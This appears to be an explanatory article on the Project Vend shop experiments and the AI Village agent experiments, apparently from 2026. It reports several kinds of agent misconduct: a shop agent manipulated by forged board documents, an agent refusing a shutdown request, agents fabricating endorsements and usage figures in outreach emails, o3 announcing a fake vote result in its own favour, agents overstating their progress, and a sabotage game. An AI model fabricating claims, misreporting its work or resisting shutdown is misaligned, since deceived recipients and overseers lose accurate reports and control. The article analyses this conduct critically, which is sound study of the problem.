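After a week, the newsroom switched to the newer setup, with Sonnet 4.5 and Seymour Cash as manager. Seymour Cash ended the giveaways, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the free-for-all came back with forged company documents. According to them, the business existed partly to bring joy to the newsroom, and its board had suspended Seymour Cash's powers and all for-profit sales. Claudius told Seymour Cash, who accepted the decision after the two agents discussed it, and everything was free again.

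Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have failed because its context window had filled up, making it easier to lose track of its goals and rules. That may have contributed, but a larger context window would not have helped Claudius determine whether the board existed. To reject the documents, it needed a way to check who could change its instructions, such as a rule that only Andon Labs could. Seymour Cash was supposed to be a safeguard, but it ran on the same model and heard about the board from Claudius. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's red team, told Stern that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the versions of Claude that customers use.

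Stern considered the experiment a disaster. Graham considered it successful red teaming, a deliberate search for a system's weaknesses, and saw every failure as something to fix. He called the journalists the "most eloquent red teamers" he had ever seen. Red teaming is a fair description of what Anthropic had invited them to do, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the losses, since most office workers would not forge board minutes to get free snacks.

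The newsroom test gives less support to Graham's other claim, that earlier models would have done far worse. It is the closest thing in Project Vend to a direct comparison, because the same group of journalists tried an old setup and a new one within three weeks. Both ended up giving everything away. The newer setup may well have been harder to break, since the journalists had a week of practice by then and used more elaborate deceptions. But Stern does not report separate losses for the two rounds, so it is hard to say how much better it was.

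### Project Vend in 2026

The shop was still running in 2026. In June, Petersson told Lichtenberg that six months after the launch it was doing so well that it was getting "a bit boring", and that a year on, humans probably could not do much better. But Petersson gave no sales figures, and there is still no human-run shop to compare it with. Anthropic also reported in December 2025 that the agents still needed a great deal of human support, both to move goods and to resolve awkward situations with customers.

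According to Backlund's account in Latent Space, the agents had moved to the latest Sonnet model and Claudius was better at not quoting prices that were too low, so it had less need of a strict manager. Seymour Cash now looked after new projects, such as a plan to sell a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests. This is closer to the division of labour that had worked with Clothius.

The agents could also now buy things from Amazon by operating the website, which they could not do in 2025. This gave them a new way to interfere with each other's work. Seymour Cash once told Claudius not to buy an item because Seymour Cash would order it instead. Claudius had already started the checkout, did not read the message in time, and cheerfully reported that it had placed the order. Seymour Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had not followed its orders, and that they would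 have to talk about Claudius's job.

Andon Labs tested a similar agent, Vendo, with about 25 editors and reporters at Fortune, who asked it to buy supplies for a conference and immediately tried to break it. Vendo refused to buy firearms or marijuana. One editor used Claude to forge a letter on the hotel's letterhead to make a request look official, and Vendo rejected that too. A single forged letter is a small test, but the same general kind of deception had worked on Seymour Cash about half a year earlier.

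Vendo also refused when a staff member asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a human. An agent that shut down whenever a customer asked would be very easy to sabotage. Refusing the same request from Andon Labs would be much more worrying, but Lichtenberg does not report that anyone tested this.

Vendo's actual failures came from its workload. With dozens of requests at once, it lost track of several orders and recorded some items as bought when they were not. It then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived just in time. Petersson said the agent was very good at a single task but became overwhelmed by a hundred in parallel, a problem Claudius also had in its first month.

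An office refrigerator is an easy business in some ways, because curious customers are a few steps away and people are on hand to restock it. In December 2026 the company published a harder test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, in which models come up with their own businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. All 15 lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra came first with an average loss of $89, though it sold nothing. Few human founders would be in profit after 77 hours either, and Claudius had needed months of fixes to make a profit, even with customers who came to it.

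## How does the AI Village work, and what have its agents achieved?

The AI Village gives agents from competing companies a new goal every week or few weeks and lets them pursue it on the live internet. In 2025 the agents raised about $2,000 for charity, held a park event that 23 people attended, sold merchandise and recruited 39 people for a psychology experiment that had no experimental conditions. People helped a lot with the fundraiser and the park event, but much less after the organisers closed the group chat to viewers that summer. In 2026 more capable agents repeated the fundraiser and raised only $510.

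### Computers, goals and growth

Each agent has its own Google and GitHub accounts and its own Linux computer, on which it can install any software. An organiser starts each goal by posting a message in the group chat, and the agents' system prompts then include a reminder of the goal. According to Binksmith, the organisers typically send at most four more messages a week, for example to explain a technical fault or redirect agents that have strayed far from the goal. Agents keep their memory notes from one goal to the next, so an agent that joined in spring 2025 starts each new project with a condensed record of the earlier ones.

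The organisers rarely remove a model. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, the organisers' review of the year, Tekofsky explains that they retired Grok 4 because it could not use the tools, and OpenAI's o3 because it had spent months spreading false information to the other agents. By mid-2026 the agents usually worked in two chat rooms, one for the most capable models from the leading developers and one for the rest. This kept weaker models from distracting the strongest.

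The scaffold has changed too. Asterisk reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 once kept promising to make progress, then quit 80 minutes early. The organisers eventually added an automatic nudge for idle agents.

In the table below, the last column multiplies the number of agents by their daily hours.

| Period | Agents | Hours per weekday | Agent-hours per weekday |
|---|---|---|---|
| April–June 2025 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
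| July–September 2025 | 7 | 3 | 21 |
| October–December 2025 | 10 | 4–5 | 40–50 |
| June 2026 | More than 15 | 4 | More than 60 |
| August 2026 | 27 | 8 | 216 |

In August there were also 11 agents in a side Village that is open to people, according to the organisers' post *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*.

The running cost of about $10,000 a month dates from June 2026, before this last expansion. If costs rose in line with agent-hours, the August bill would have been around $35,000, though cheaper models could have kept it lower. *My pitch for the AI Village*, written by a donor, makes a "wild" guess that AI safety funders should give the project $4 million a year.

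### From the charity drive to the newsletter

In the Village's first months, anyone watching could write in the group chat. Binksmith recalls that viewers got agents unstuck, sent them on random quests and occasionally trolled them. The early agents were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do that they needed viewers' help to make progress.

The agents' first goal was to choose a charity and raise as much money for it as they could. In 38 days they raised $1,984 for Helen Keller International and the Malaria Consortium, according to AI Digest's timeline. (Claude models write the summaries in this timeline and on AI Digest's other Village pages, which carry a notice that the summaries may contain mistakes.) Claude 3.7 Sonnet raised most of the money. It set up the donation page and gained hundreds of Twitter followers, but the donors were mainly people already watching the Village.

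The agents then had to write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person. They got sidetracked searching for venues and wasted more than eight hours on a contact list that did not exist. In June, 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco for a performance of their interactive science fiction story, "Resonance". Viewers were in the chat throughout. According to AI Digest's timeline, free pizzas "mysteriously" appeared just as the agents were working out how to order some. Somebody must have bought them, which shows how hard it is to say what the agents achieved by themselves.

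In the merchandise contest, which began on 26 June 2025, four agents competed to make the most profit from their own online shops. Claude Opus 4 won with $126, while its competitors made about $40 each. Tekofsky puts total sales at $200, but that figure may be profit rather than sales, because Opus 4 and just two competitors with $40 each would together have made $206.

It is also unclear how much of the contest the agents ran without input from viewers. Tekofsky lists the $200 among the results achieved with the chat closed, but also writes that the organisers closed it midway through the contest. According to Binksmith, the chat stayed open until August, which would cover the whole contest. Viewers did not always help, and some trolled the agents with stories about surging squirrel stocks.

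The chat was already closed when the agents started newsletters late in the year. Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter, the most popular, gained 98 subscribers in a week. It had 106 by Tekofsky's review in February 2026, so it had almost stopped growing once the agents moved on to other goals.

Tekofsky calls the later results almost fully autonomous, but adds that the agents' customers and audience were often viewers of the Village. An unknown shop or newsletter would have had a harder time. Still, subscribing to an agent's newsletter helps it much less than telling it which button to press.

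The agents did a lot of work on some other goals, with little effect. In October 2025 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global poverty as much as they could. They built a website for checking which benefits a person can claim, then emailed more than 50 charities and other organisations about it. AI Digest's timeline records no replies, though Asterisk mentions one polite and probably automatic rejection.

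In a chess tournament, Opus 4.5 played 15 matches and Claude 3.7 Sonnet played 8, which Tekofsky cites as a sign of how much faster newer agents work. But the only checkmates came from agents that let the chess program Stockfish choose their moves, so the number of matches is little evidence of how well the agents played.

The organisers also ran a few trials in which one agent pursued a Village goal alone, and it typically did about as well as the whole Village. If that result holds up, the additional agents made the project more interesting to watch but added little to its output in 2025. One exception was a contest to play as many computer games as possible. Agents announced which games they were beating, and those who copied them scored higher than they would have alone. When the organisers repeated the contest without shared information, agents stuck with the first game they tried.

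### The psychology study

On 8 September 2025 the organisers gave six agents two weeks to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. The agents chose to study how an AI's personality affects people's trust in its recommendations.

According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, they planned a 3 × 3 × 2 factorial design. In a factorial design, researchers vary several features at once and test every combination. Two features with three versions each and another with two versions give:

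3 × 3 × 2 = 18 conditions

The agents planned to assign each participant at random to one of these 18 conditions. They also wanted five scenarios, which made 90 versions of the material. *Research Robots*, the AI Village organisers' account of the study, gives the number of conditions as 90, probably a mix-up with the number of versions.

Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that the study needed 126 participants. That is only seven per condition, but a factorial design can compare much larger groups. For example, the agents could have tested the feature with two versions by comparing 63 people with the other 63.

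The organisers thought the design was good, but the agents had no way to carry it out. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had even made up rooms and time slots for an in-person study, although the agents had no venue, budget or physical bodies.

The agents' plans also promised participants payment, confidentiality and ethics approval, none of which the agents could provide. The organisers worried that these promises would mislead people, so they stepped in and suggested a design without them. GPT-5 built a survey that falsely mentioned payment and an ethics review board, but never showed it to anyone.

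The promise of confidentiality remained until 16 September, when an organiser called Zak pointed out that everything in the Village is public. The agents then removed it and warned participants that anyone could read their answers. According to AI Digest, this happened before the main recruitment drive, so the organisers seem to have caught the problem in time, though the agents had missed it.

Meanwhile, the agents struggled to put a form online. Their Google links kept failing, which o3 recorded as number 26 on its list of supposed software bugs. The organisers think the agents were probably damaging the links themselves when they condensed their memory notes, since one wrong character in the long random string breaks a link. The agents switched to the survey service Typeform, found that its free version accepted only ten responses, and needed Zak to upgrade the account for $59 a month.

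Finding participants was harder still. Discord blocked the agents with CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. Reddit blocked them too, and Twitter had suspended some of their accounts. Emails to more than 25 professors brought in almost nobody. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most success, first with an email campaign and then with a post on Twitter, though it had made up most of the email addresses. The organisers had reminded the agents that they could use Twitter, email and human helpers, and these worked best.

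The survey got 39 responses, 31% of the target. Most respondents were men between 25 and 34 with college degrees. On the last day, Opus 4.1 exported the data and found that nobody had been assigned to any of the 18 conditions. The survey had asked for the last digit of each person's birth year, which the agents had planned to use to assign conditions, but they never built that step. Without groups to compare, they could not draw any conclusions about the effect of an AI's personality.

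The sorting method would not have worked anyway, because one digit can produce at most ten groups and the design needed 18. Even with a better method, each condition would have had about two of the 39 people.

The organisers make the fair point that students often make similar mistakes in their first experiment, but a student usually has a supervisor who would notice a missing condition before the survey went out. Opus 4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro all tested the form without noticing the omission. The organisers conclude that the agents could design a good experiment but could only carry out a bad one.

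### Why Gemini 2.5 Pro believed it was trapped

Gemini 2.5 Pro had trouble with its computer from early on. In June 2025 it looked for technical support on Twitter and accidentally posted its password, according to AI Digest's *Holiday*. Twitter then suspended its account. In the merchandise contest that followed, it spent most of two weeks unable to list a product for sale. Gemini decided that the system was full of bugs and that it was trapped, and published "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI: My Plea for Help".

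Gemini's actual problem was mostly that it kept missing the buttons. If an agent's click coordinates are slightly off, nothing happens, and the next screenshot may look the same as if the button were broken. Gemini assumed the buttons were broken and wrote this in its memory notes.

Gemini then kept believing this because of its notes. Each time the scaffold cleared its context, Gemini started again with a list of bugs but without the screenshots that might have cast doubt on them. When it misclicked again, it expected a bug, mistook the error for one and added it to the list. Asterisk describes this as a general problem with condensed memories, which keep a conclusion but lose the uncertainty that should have gone with it.

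Gemini's complaints also led other agents to doubt their own computers, and o3 spent weeks keeping the list of supposed bugs. During a debate contest in early September, the agents found they could not reproduce 48% of the bugs they had reported.

The organisers ended the episode by fixing Gemini's computer and talking to Gemini until its messages became more positive. They later published Gemini's account as *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, and said the episode had "seemed like" a mental health crisis. The transcripts show what Gemini wrote and did, but we can't tell from them whether it felt anything.

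Tekofsky acknowledges that the Village doesn't provide a way to tell how much of this was due to the model and how much to its notes, because it runs only one copy of each model, with one set of memories. A second Gemini 2.5 Pro with empty notes might have misclicked just as often without ever deciding that it was trapped.

Events in 2026 suggest that both mattered. That June, the same agent wrote a "Hostile Environment Manifesto" about an intelligent adversary inside its system. This time the organisers asked the other agents to help. According to AI Digest's *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), Gemini wanted to dismantle its firewall to get around what it thought was a network blockade, and the others urged it to run two simple checks first. One fetched data from the internet, and the other simulated installing a program. Both worked, which showed that there was no blockade, and Gemini withdrew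 its theory.

The conversation took nine minutes, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, and the correction was still in Gemini's notes a week later, so the notes could evidently preserve true conclusions as well as false ones. But Gemini kept misclicking, and the organisers observed that it now blamed everything on bugs instead of an adversary. AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro*, a profile of the agent from late November 2026, says the retraction did not last long. That month Gemini reported that a website's search function was "completely broken", then conceded that its test had been flawed.

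Newer models from Google have done better, though their memories can still go wrong. Tekofsky found that Gemini 3 Pro kept going after setbacks without expressing distress. In spring 2026, its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticed that agents on some discussion threads were talking to themselves, and made a note to avoid those threads. Tekofsky (2026), in *More capable AI, less money raised*, compared the model's memory before and after it was condensed and found that the note had become a warning about "context collapse within the simulation".

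### Why did the second fundraiser raise less?

In spring 2026 the organisers repeated their first goal with newer models, running them for a similar number of hours. The agents chose to raise money for Doctors Without Borders. In early April they had $65 from two donors, according to an update that Gemini 3.1 Pro (bot) (2026) posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where readers voted it down. They finished with $510, about a quarter of what the 2025 agents had raised.

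Tekofsky's main explanation is that people were less excited. In 2025, most of the money came from viewers, who could also talk to the agents and help them. A year later the chat was closed, and many people were using agents at work, so a fundraiser run by AI was less novel.

This is plausible, but the closed chat can't be the full explanation, because Opus 4.5 had found its 98 newsletter subscribers with the chat closed. Those people might not have donated, since subscribing is much easier than giving money, but an agent could clearly reach an audience without viewers in the chat.

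How the agents spent their time probably mattered too. They had just spent a week interacting with agents outside the Village, and they aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which are unlikely donors. Claude Opus wrote 187,270 of the 187,460 comments on ClawPrint, a small blogging platform for agents. GPT-5.4 had barely ten followers on Twitter, where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had gained hundreds the year before.

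Another reason, according to Asterisk, is that the agents feared people would not trust an appeal from an AI, so they put more work into proving that the money would reach the charity than into finding donors. The appeal by Claude Sonnet 4.6 (bot) fits this description, with its live progress tracker and its assurance that the donation platform charged no fees. Outreach had also become harder because the agents had rules against contacting strangers unprompted and hesitated to open social media accounts.

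The two years differed in so many ways that it's impossible to say which difference mattered most. The totals are also so small that a single extra donation of $500 would have nearly doubled the 2026 result. The organisers could test part of their explanation by running the same fundraiser in the main Village and in the side Village that is open to people. If the open one raised much more per agent, that would be good evidence that having people in the Village brings in donations.

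Tekofsky rejects the idea that the 2025 models were better fundraisers, and points out that the 2026 agents produced several websites, a promotional video and a quiz. These agents were certainly better at making things, but it is much less clear whether they were better at persuading people to donate, because they hardly tried to reach potential donors.

### Goals since the fundraiser, and research on the transcripts

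In June 2026 the organisers asked the agents to reduce global suffering. According to AI Digest's *Reduce global suffering as much as you can!* (2026), agents in the room for the strongest models built a 14-topic first-aid guide that works offline and got Bing to list it, though this doesn't mean that anyone has used it. Agents in the other room ran millions of arithmetic loops to raise a score for "impressiveness" until an organiser stepped in. They then completed 16 classic text adventure games.

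Another goal required the agents to fine-tune a model to be their leader by training it further on examples they chose. GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate description of what the leader should be like, and Claude Opus 4.7 instantly agreed to it. AI Village published the result in July under the title "A barking simpleton".

Gemini 2.5 Pro spent much of the summer and autumn writing poems and had produced more than 4,400 by 6 November. Claude Opus 4.8 published them and caught duplicate titles. On 11 November the agents began a census of the world's AI agents, with a live map, and they were still working on it late that month. Gemini's job was to add changes to the project only when authorised, but it added some that nobody had assigned to it and approved another after checking three of its 12 items. GPT-6 Astra told it several times to stop. Gemini 2.5 Pro was an old model by then, so its mistakes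 are weak evidence of what the leading models of late 2026 can do.

In June 2026 the organisers announced that researchers could request more than a year of Village transcripts through Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. AI Digest has since offered grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for work on the transcripts. It has also published a study of persuasion by DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a guest post that treats Gemini as a case of "compounding misalignment", in which a model drifts further and further from what its developers intended. The organisers accept the view that despair over its failures caused Gemini's drift, although evidence from one copy of one model cannot establish the cause.

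The organisers have also used the transcripts to count how often agents agree to each other's requests. Other agents made 450 requests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed to 96% of them and followed through on 88%. The others agreed to 97% of Gemini's requests. This willingness makes the agents useful colleagues, but it may also help explain how one agent's imaginary bugs came to affect the whole group.

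Transcripts alone cannot show what a fresh copy of Gemini would have done, but experiments in a newer programme might. MATS's *AI Village*, a research fellowship supervised by Tekofsky, lets fellows with approved projects run their own experiments on the Village's setup at the Village's expense.

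## Did the agents tell people the truth?

The agents often did not. In the autumn of 2025, the Claude agents in the AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to charities, games journalists and other strangers. Most of the emails contained false statements, which usually made the agents' work look better than it was. It is less clear whether the agents were lying, because that depends on why they wrote the false statements, which is hard to establish. Agents in 2026 seem to have described their results more accurately, but they have had far fewer chances to mislead strangers.

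### How a refusal became an endorsement

The best-documented false claim came from the poverty goal. On 28 October 2025 the agents started emailing charities about their benefits website. Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that only one charity, Heifer International, answered. Two of its representatives replied separately, one to Opus 4.1 and one to Claude Sonnet 4.5, and both declined. According to Asterisk, the rejection was likely automated, in which case nobody at Heifer may have looked at the website.

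Opus 4.1 interpreted its rejection correctly. Sonnet 4.5 wrote in its chain of thought, the text a model produces before it acts, that Heifer's reply "shows they read and reviewed our tool". Heifer had written only that it could not accept the request and that its selection procedure was complex. Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof", a marketing term for evidence that other people already trust a product.

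Over dozens of emails, the agents turned this into something much grander:

- Sonnet 4.5 wrote that Heifer found the tool "valuable" and had tested how fast it loaded, a test that OpenAI's o3 had actually done. In one email, the tester was Heifer's senior director.
- Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool, and that one or two more charities were about to start using it.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet added that Heifer had pointed out the tool's potential for addiction recovery programmes.
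- Opus 4.1, which had received a refusal itself, described the tool as "Heifer International validated and deploying globally".

In the most inflated version Asterisk quotes, Heifer's teams were using the tool to check the eligibility of more than 100 million people, and it had cut their manual screening time by 90%.

The organisers found both Heifer's refusal and Sonnet 4.5's claim about social proof in Opus 4.1's memory notes, with nothing to reconcile them. Tekofsky calls this doublethink. Opus 4.1 may have written "validated" because another agent had told it so, but the notes recorded no deployment that would explain "deploying globally".

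The original misreading also appears in the project's public history. AI Digest's *Reduce global poverty as much as you can* (2025) is a summary by Sonnet 4.5, the model that misread the email. It opens by reporting zero responses, but later mentions Heifer's refusal and adds that the charity "had at least reviewed the screener".

### The rest of the 300 emails

In November the agents had to create a popular daily puzzle game, which they also promoted by email. Most of the Claude agents started out accurately and drifted from the facts after five to ten emails, this time without a misread reply to explain it. Sonnet 4.5 was inaccurate from the start, telling the makers of a gaming channel that it had followed them "for years". Haiku 4.5 wrote that major healthcare organisations had deployed the game nationwide, Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were using it as a warm-up, and 3.7 Sonnet sent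 invented testimonials and usage figures. According to AI Digest's *Create a popular daily puzzle game like Wordle*, the game had about 25 visitors by the end.

That summary, also written by Sonnet 4.5, repeats some doubtful figures from the agents. They reported that all 60 emails in one batch to health organisations arrived, and that 29% of the healthcare emails led to a click. If the 29% refers to those 60 emails, that is about 17 clicks. But the agents also attributed 45–57% of the game's traffic to email, which would be only 11 to 14 of the 25 visitors. Some people may have clicked twice, or the figures may be wrong.

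Tekofsky found that the Claude agents had made up most of the addresses in the two campaigns, and that only a few dozen emails reached anyone. Most of the false claims therefore misled nobody. The agents' delivery figures are poor evidence of how many people they reached, because an email that doesn't bounce may still land in an inbox that no one reads.

Other companies' models sent far fewer emails:

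| Model | Outreach emails | Accuracy of the emails | Other reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude models | About 300 attempted in total | Most contained false statements | Several overstated what they had achieved |
| GPT-5 | 7 | Repeated the Heifer claim and made up endorsements | No obvious falsehoods found |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | Truthful | Some overstatement; blamed its own misclicks on bugs |
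| o3 | 0 | – | Invented data, resources and a vote result |

Tekofsky named Gemini 2.5 Pro the most honest agent so far, but seven emails are very little to go on. The Claude agents usually began to drift after five to ten, so Gemini stopped at about the point where trouble started for them. Even if a model had a one-in-five chance of putting a falsehood in each email, it would still send seven clean ones about a fifth of the time:

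0.8⁷ ≈ 0.21

Gemini also spent much of the poverty campaign trying to get its email to work. The comparison shows that the Claude agents made a lot of false claims, but it doesn't show that the other agents would have behaved better if they had sent 75 emails each.

The Claude agents also overstated their work to the organisers and to each other. In the merchandise contest, 3.7 Sonnet reported sending outreach emails and setting up landing pages, until a fan wrote to point out that it had done neither. Claude Opus 4 reported completing more than 50 tests of its abilities but had done only a fraction of them. Opus 4.1 said it was winning at mahjong when it had not matched a single pair of tiles. These cases are in some ways more worrying than the emails, because exaggeration is common in marketing but an inaccurate progress report is useless.

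### o3's placeholders and the 93-person list

o3's falsehoods often began as placeholders. A placeholder is made-up data that fills a gap until the real data arrives, and it is harmless as long as somebody remembers to replace it. When o3 got stuck creating a Twitter account, it proposed a made-up name and password and carried on. Tekofsky's hypothesis is that when an agent condenses its notes, the details survive but the remark that they are made up does not.

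To test this, the organisers compared o3 with the other models in the Village. They found that o3 much more often invented placeholder data and then forgot it was fake. For example, when they gave agents fresh memories and asked for a personal website, o3 made up a person called Alex Doe. Tekofsky gives no counts, so it is hard to say how large the difference was.

The 93-person contact list, which took up more than eight hours of the Village's time in June 2025, shows how such an invention could spread. According to AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap*, o3 was helping to organise the park event when it mentioned a mailing list of 93 people and told 3.7 Sonnet to look it up. Sonnet created an empty file with a convincing name, "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", and all four agents spent four days trying to recover its contents. Opus 4 eventually tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and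 ended up with the addresses of the other agents and the Village's helpdesk.

o3 even reported SHA-256 hashes for the missing files, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* (2025). A hash is a kind of fingerprint that software calculates from a file's contents, so o3 could not have calculated one for a file that didn't exist. Several viewers told the agents that the list was imaginary, but they kept searching. On 13 June an organiser wrote that the lost sign-ups they remembered had never existed, and that one agent had probably hallucinated them before all of them recorded the mistake.

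Agents do not always accept such corrections. Asterisk reports that agents once searched for a hallucinated document for a day, then interpreted the humans' correction as gaslighting. They treated the logs of their search as evidence that the document was real. An agent later wrote up the incident as a "formative moment in village history".

Forgotten placeholders can't explain everything o3 did. During the same event, viewers wanted a public vote on whether o3 should remain in charge. When they asked for the result, o3 announced one in its own favour without having looked at the votes. 3.7 Sonnet checked and found that 9 out of 13 were against o3, and o3 then gave up the position.

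### The search for stated intent

In November 2025 Tekofsky wrote that the organisers had run 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each without noticing a "smoking gun", a case where an agent stated in its chain of thought that it intended to lie and then did so. In February 2026, in the organisers' review of the year, Tekofsky reported 64 cases in which agents expressed an intention to fabricate information and then did it. For example, agents gave fake web addresses or claimed to have taken actions they never took.

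The two statements are compatible, because the first describes what the organisers had noticed by November. The false claims in the emails and o3's placeholders then led them to review 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, and they found cases they had missed. The November statement therefore no longer accurately describes what happened in the Village.

The 64 cases amount to about one in 1,700 summaries, but this is not the rate at which the agents lied, because much of what they do is routine clicking and typing, with nobody to deceive. If, for example, only one summary in 50 came from a moment when an agent was reporting something to someone, there would be 2,180 such moments, and 64 cases would be about one in 34. The true share is unknown. The count also leaves out falsehoods without a stated intention, including the Heifer claims, where the organisers found no sign of a plan to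 exaggerate.

A summary of a model's reasoning may omit the sentence that matters, and even the full text may not reflect how the model arrived at its answer. Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) explains that such text, like a tutor's explanation, describes a reasonable way to think through a problem but is not a record of what happened inside the model.

In *Examining the Faithfulness of Deepseek R1's Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Cornish and Rogers (2025) gave the model hints and checked whether its reasoning mentioned them. It acknowledged strong harmful hints in 94.6% of cases but reported fewer than 2% of helpful ones, even though it rechecked its answers less often when it had a helpful hint. If other models leave out as much, the lack of a stated intention to deceive is very weak evidence that they had none.

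A stated intention is better evidence, though it also needs interpreting. A model's plan to "use a made-up link for now" is a stated intention to fabricate, but the link may be a placeholder the model later forgot to replace rather than an attempt to fool anyone.

### Error, exaggeration or deception?

Tekofsky declines to call the false claims lies, because the agents' intentions are unknown. There are at least three ways to interpret them.

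The Heifer claim started when Sonnet 4.5 misread an email, and the other agents had no particular reason to doubt the claim. Some of the agents' mistakes make them look worse. In *The Best Lack All Conviction* (2025), Davis describes leaving a comment on Claude Opus 4.5's newsletter and getting a reply from Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 looked for the comment on its own newsletter by mistake and reported that it didn't exist. Opus 4.5 then misread the website, concluded that it had hallucinated its reply, and published an essay confessing to this. A reader had to explain that the reply had been there all along.

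If the emails also contained many innocent errors, some of those errors should have undersold the tool. None of the false claims Tekofsky quotes from the emails did, although Tekofsky was choosing striking examples.

Careless exaggeration fits the emails better. Promotional emails typically mention users, partners and praise, and a model may fill in those parts even when it has nothing true to put there. When 3.7 Sonnet made up usage figures, its chain of thought included only "User growth/traction metrics to demonstrate relevance", with no source for the figures.

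Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* explains hallucinations in general in a similar way. It argues that a model that invents a name is giving its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong, and it cites research in which features related to deception became active as models hallucinated. This explanation fits cases where a model lacks a fact, but Opus 4.1 did not need to guess what Heifer thought of the tool, because the refusal was in its notes.

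Whether the emails were deceptive depends partly on the definition. *AI Deception* (Park et al., 2024) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than telling the truth. This definition doesn't require intent, and the Heifer emails arguably meet it, since their claims were skewed in the same direction and served the goal of getting charities to use the tool. Lying in the everyday sense requires the speaker to believe that the statement is false. Opus 4.1's notes come close to showing that it did, but a model can fail to use a sentence in its prompt.

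Experiments could help show why Opus 4.1 made false claims in its emails. The organisers could give a copy of the model the same notes and ask it in private what Heifer had decided. If it answered that Heifer had accepted the tool, the emails would look like errors. If it answered correctly and still wrote "deploying globally" in its next email, error would no longer be a good explanation. They could then ask for a neutral report instead of a promotional email, to see whether the exaggeration disappeared. The clearest sign of deception would be if an agent made false claims only to people who couldn't check them.

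Researchers have built similar tests in simulations. *DecepEval* (2026) contains 1,532 pairs of tasks, one neutral and one designed to induce deception, and examines whether agents claim to have verified things they did not. In *When Agents Lie*, models playing repeated games first wrote a private plan, then made a public announcement, then acted. In the games with the most deception, more than 90% of the announcements that models broke were ones they had privately planned to break. But the same model could be completely honest in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another, which is another reason not to rank the Village's models by a few weeks of email.

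Asking agents afterwards also reveals some false claims. In an experiment in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), one agent had the task of deceiving another. Agents that had made false claims acknowledged them in a later self-report in 90% of cases in one environment, but only 68% in another. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) reports that no benchmark had explicitly covered models that strategically hide that they generated information instead of looking it up, a gap directly relevant to o3's habit.

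On the current evidence, the Heifer claim probably began as an error, and most of what followed was careless exaggeration. The 64 cases in which agents stated their intent are the best evidence that some of the Village's falsehoods were deliberate.

### Newer agents in 2026

In the review of the year, Tekofsky found that agents from late 2025 tended to be more truthful than those from early 2025. For instance, o3 had made up resources such as a phone or a budget, but GPT-5.2 had not.

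The public posts from the spring 2026 fundraiser support this to some extent. In AI Village's *We hit $205 raised!*, the agents reported $205 from five supporters and linked to live data so that readers could check the total. They got one important number wrong, the 2025 agents' total, which they believed was only $232. After somebody pointed this out, AI Village published a correction with the real total, which was more than eight times as high, so what had looked like a record was still far off. The Claude agents of 2025, by contrast, had kept embellishing the Heifer claim even though the refusal was in Opus 4.1's notes.

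In June 2026, while the agents were promoting their first-aid guide, an organiser asked them to check every hour whether their approach was working. According to AI Digest, every agent in the room for the strongest models answered that its measured reach was about zero. One of them, Kimi K2.6, proposed publishing translations to reach 2.4 billion people. Claude Opus 4.8 noticed that the "translations" were just the English text with a language label in front, and objected that publishing them could mislead people in an emergency. By contrast, the other agents had repeated the mistaken Heifer claim.

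Other agents still overstated their results. That same week DeepSeek-V3.2, an older model, claimed that its home-made quiz games gave it a 320-fold advantage over the others, and called this a psychological research breakthrough. In 2026, a commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported that Village agents had cheated in a hacking challenge by simply marking tasks as completed. Outside the Village, Vendo's false purchase records at Fortune are similar, though its heavy workload may have caused them.

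Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* describes a Village experiment in which agents built a computer game together while randomly chosen saboteurs were told to sneak in references to eggs. Only Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded, each on a second attempt, and Haiku 4.5 announced its plan in the group chat. These results make it somewhat less likely that an elaborate hidden plan lay behind the 2025 emails. But the saboteurs had a harder task, because they had to get past a dozen suspicious agents, while nobody was checking the emails.

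Intent was hard to judge even in this game. Asterisk reports that Sonnet 4.5 admitted in the chat to being a saboteur and then denied having admitted it. When Opus 4.6 showed the logs, Sonnet 4.5 insisted that the others were confusing its private memory with its public messages, and some of them began to doubt the evidence. Sonnet 4.5 may have been bluffing, as the game required, or it may have lost track of what it had posted.

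The organisers restricted unsolicited messages after the 2025 email campaigns, in which the Claude agents made false claims, so nobody knows whether a 2026 model would do the same after sending dozens of promotional emails to charities. Researchers could still use the transcripts to check how accurately the agents report their own work, and Binksmith has suggested using them to find out which agents overstate their success the most.

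## What happened when agents traded with real money?

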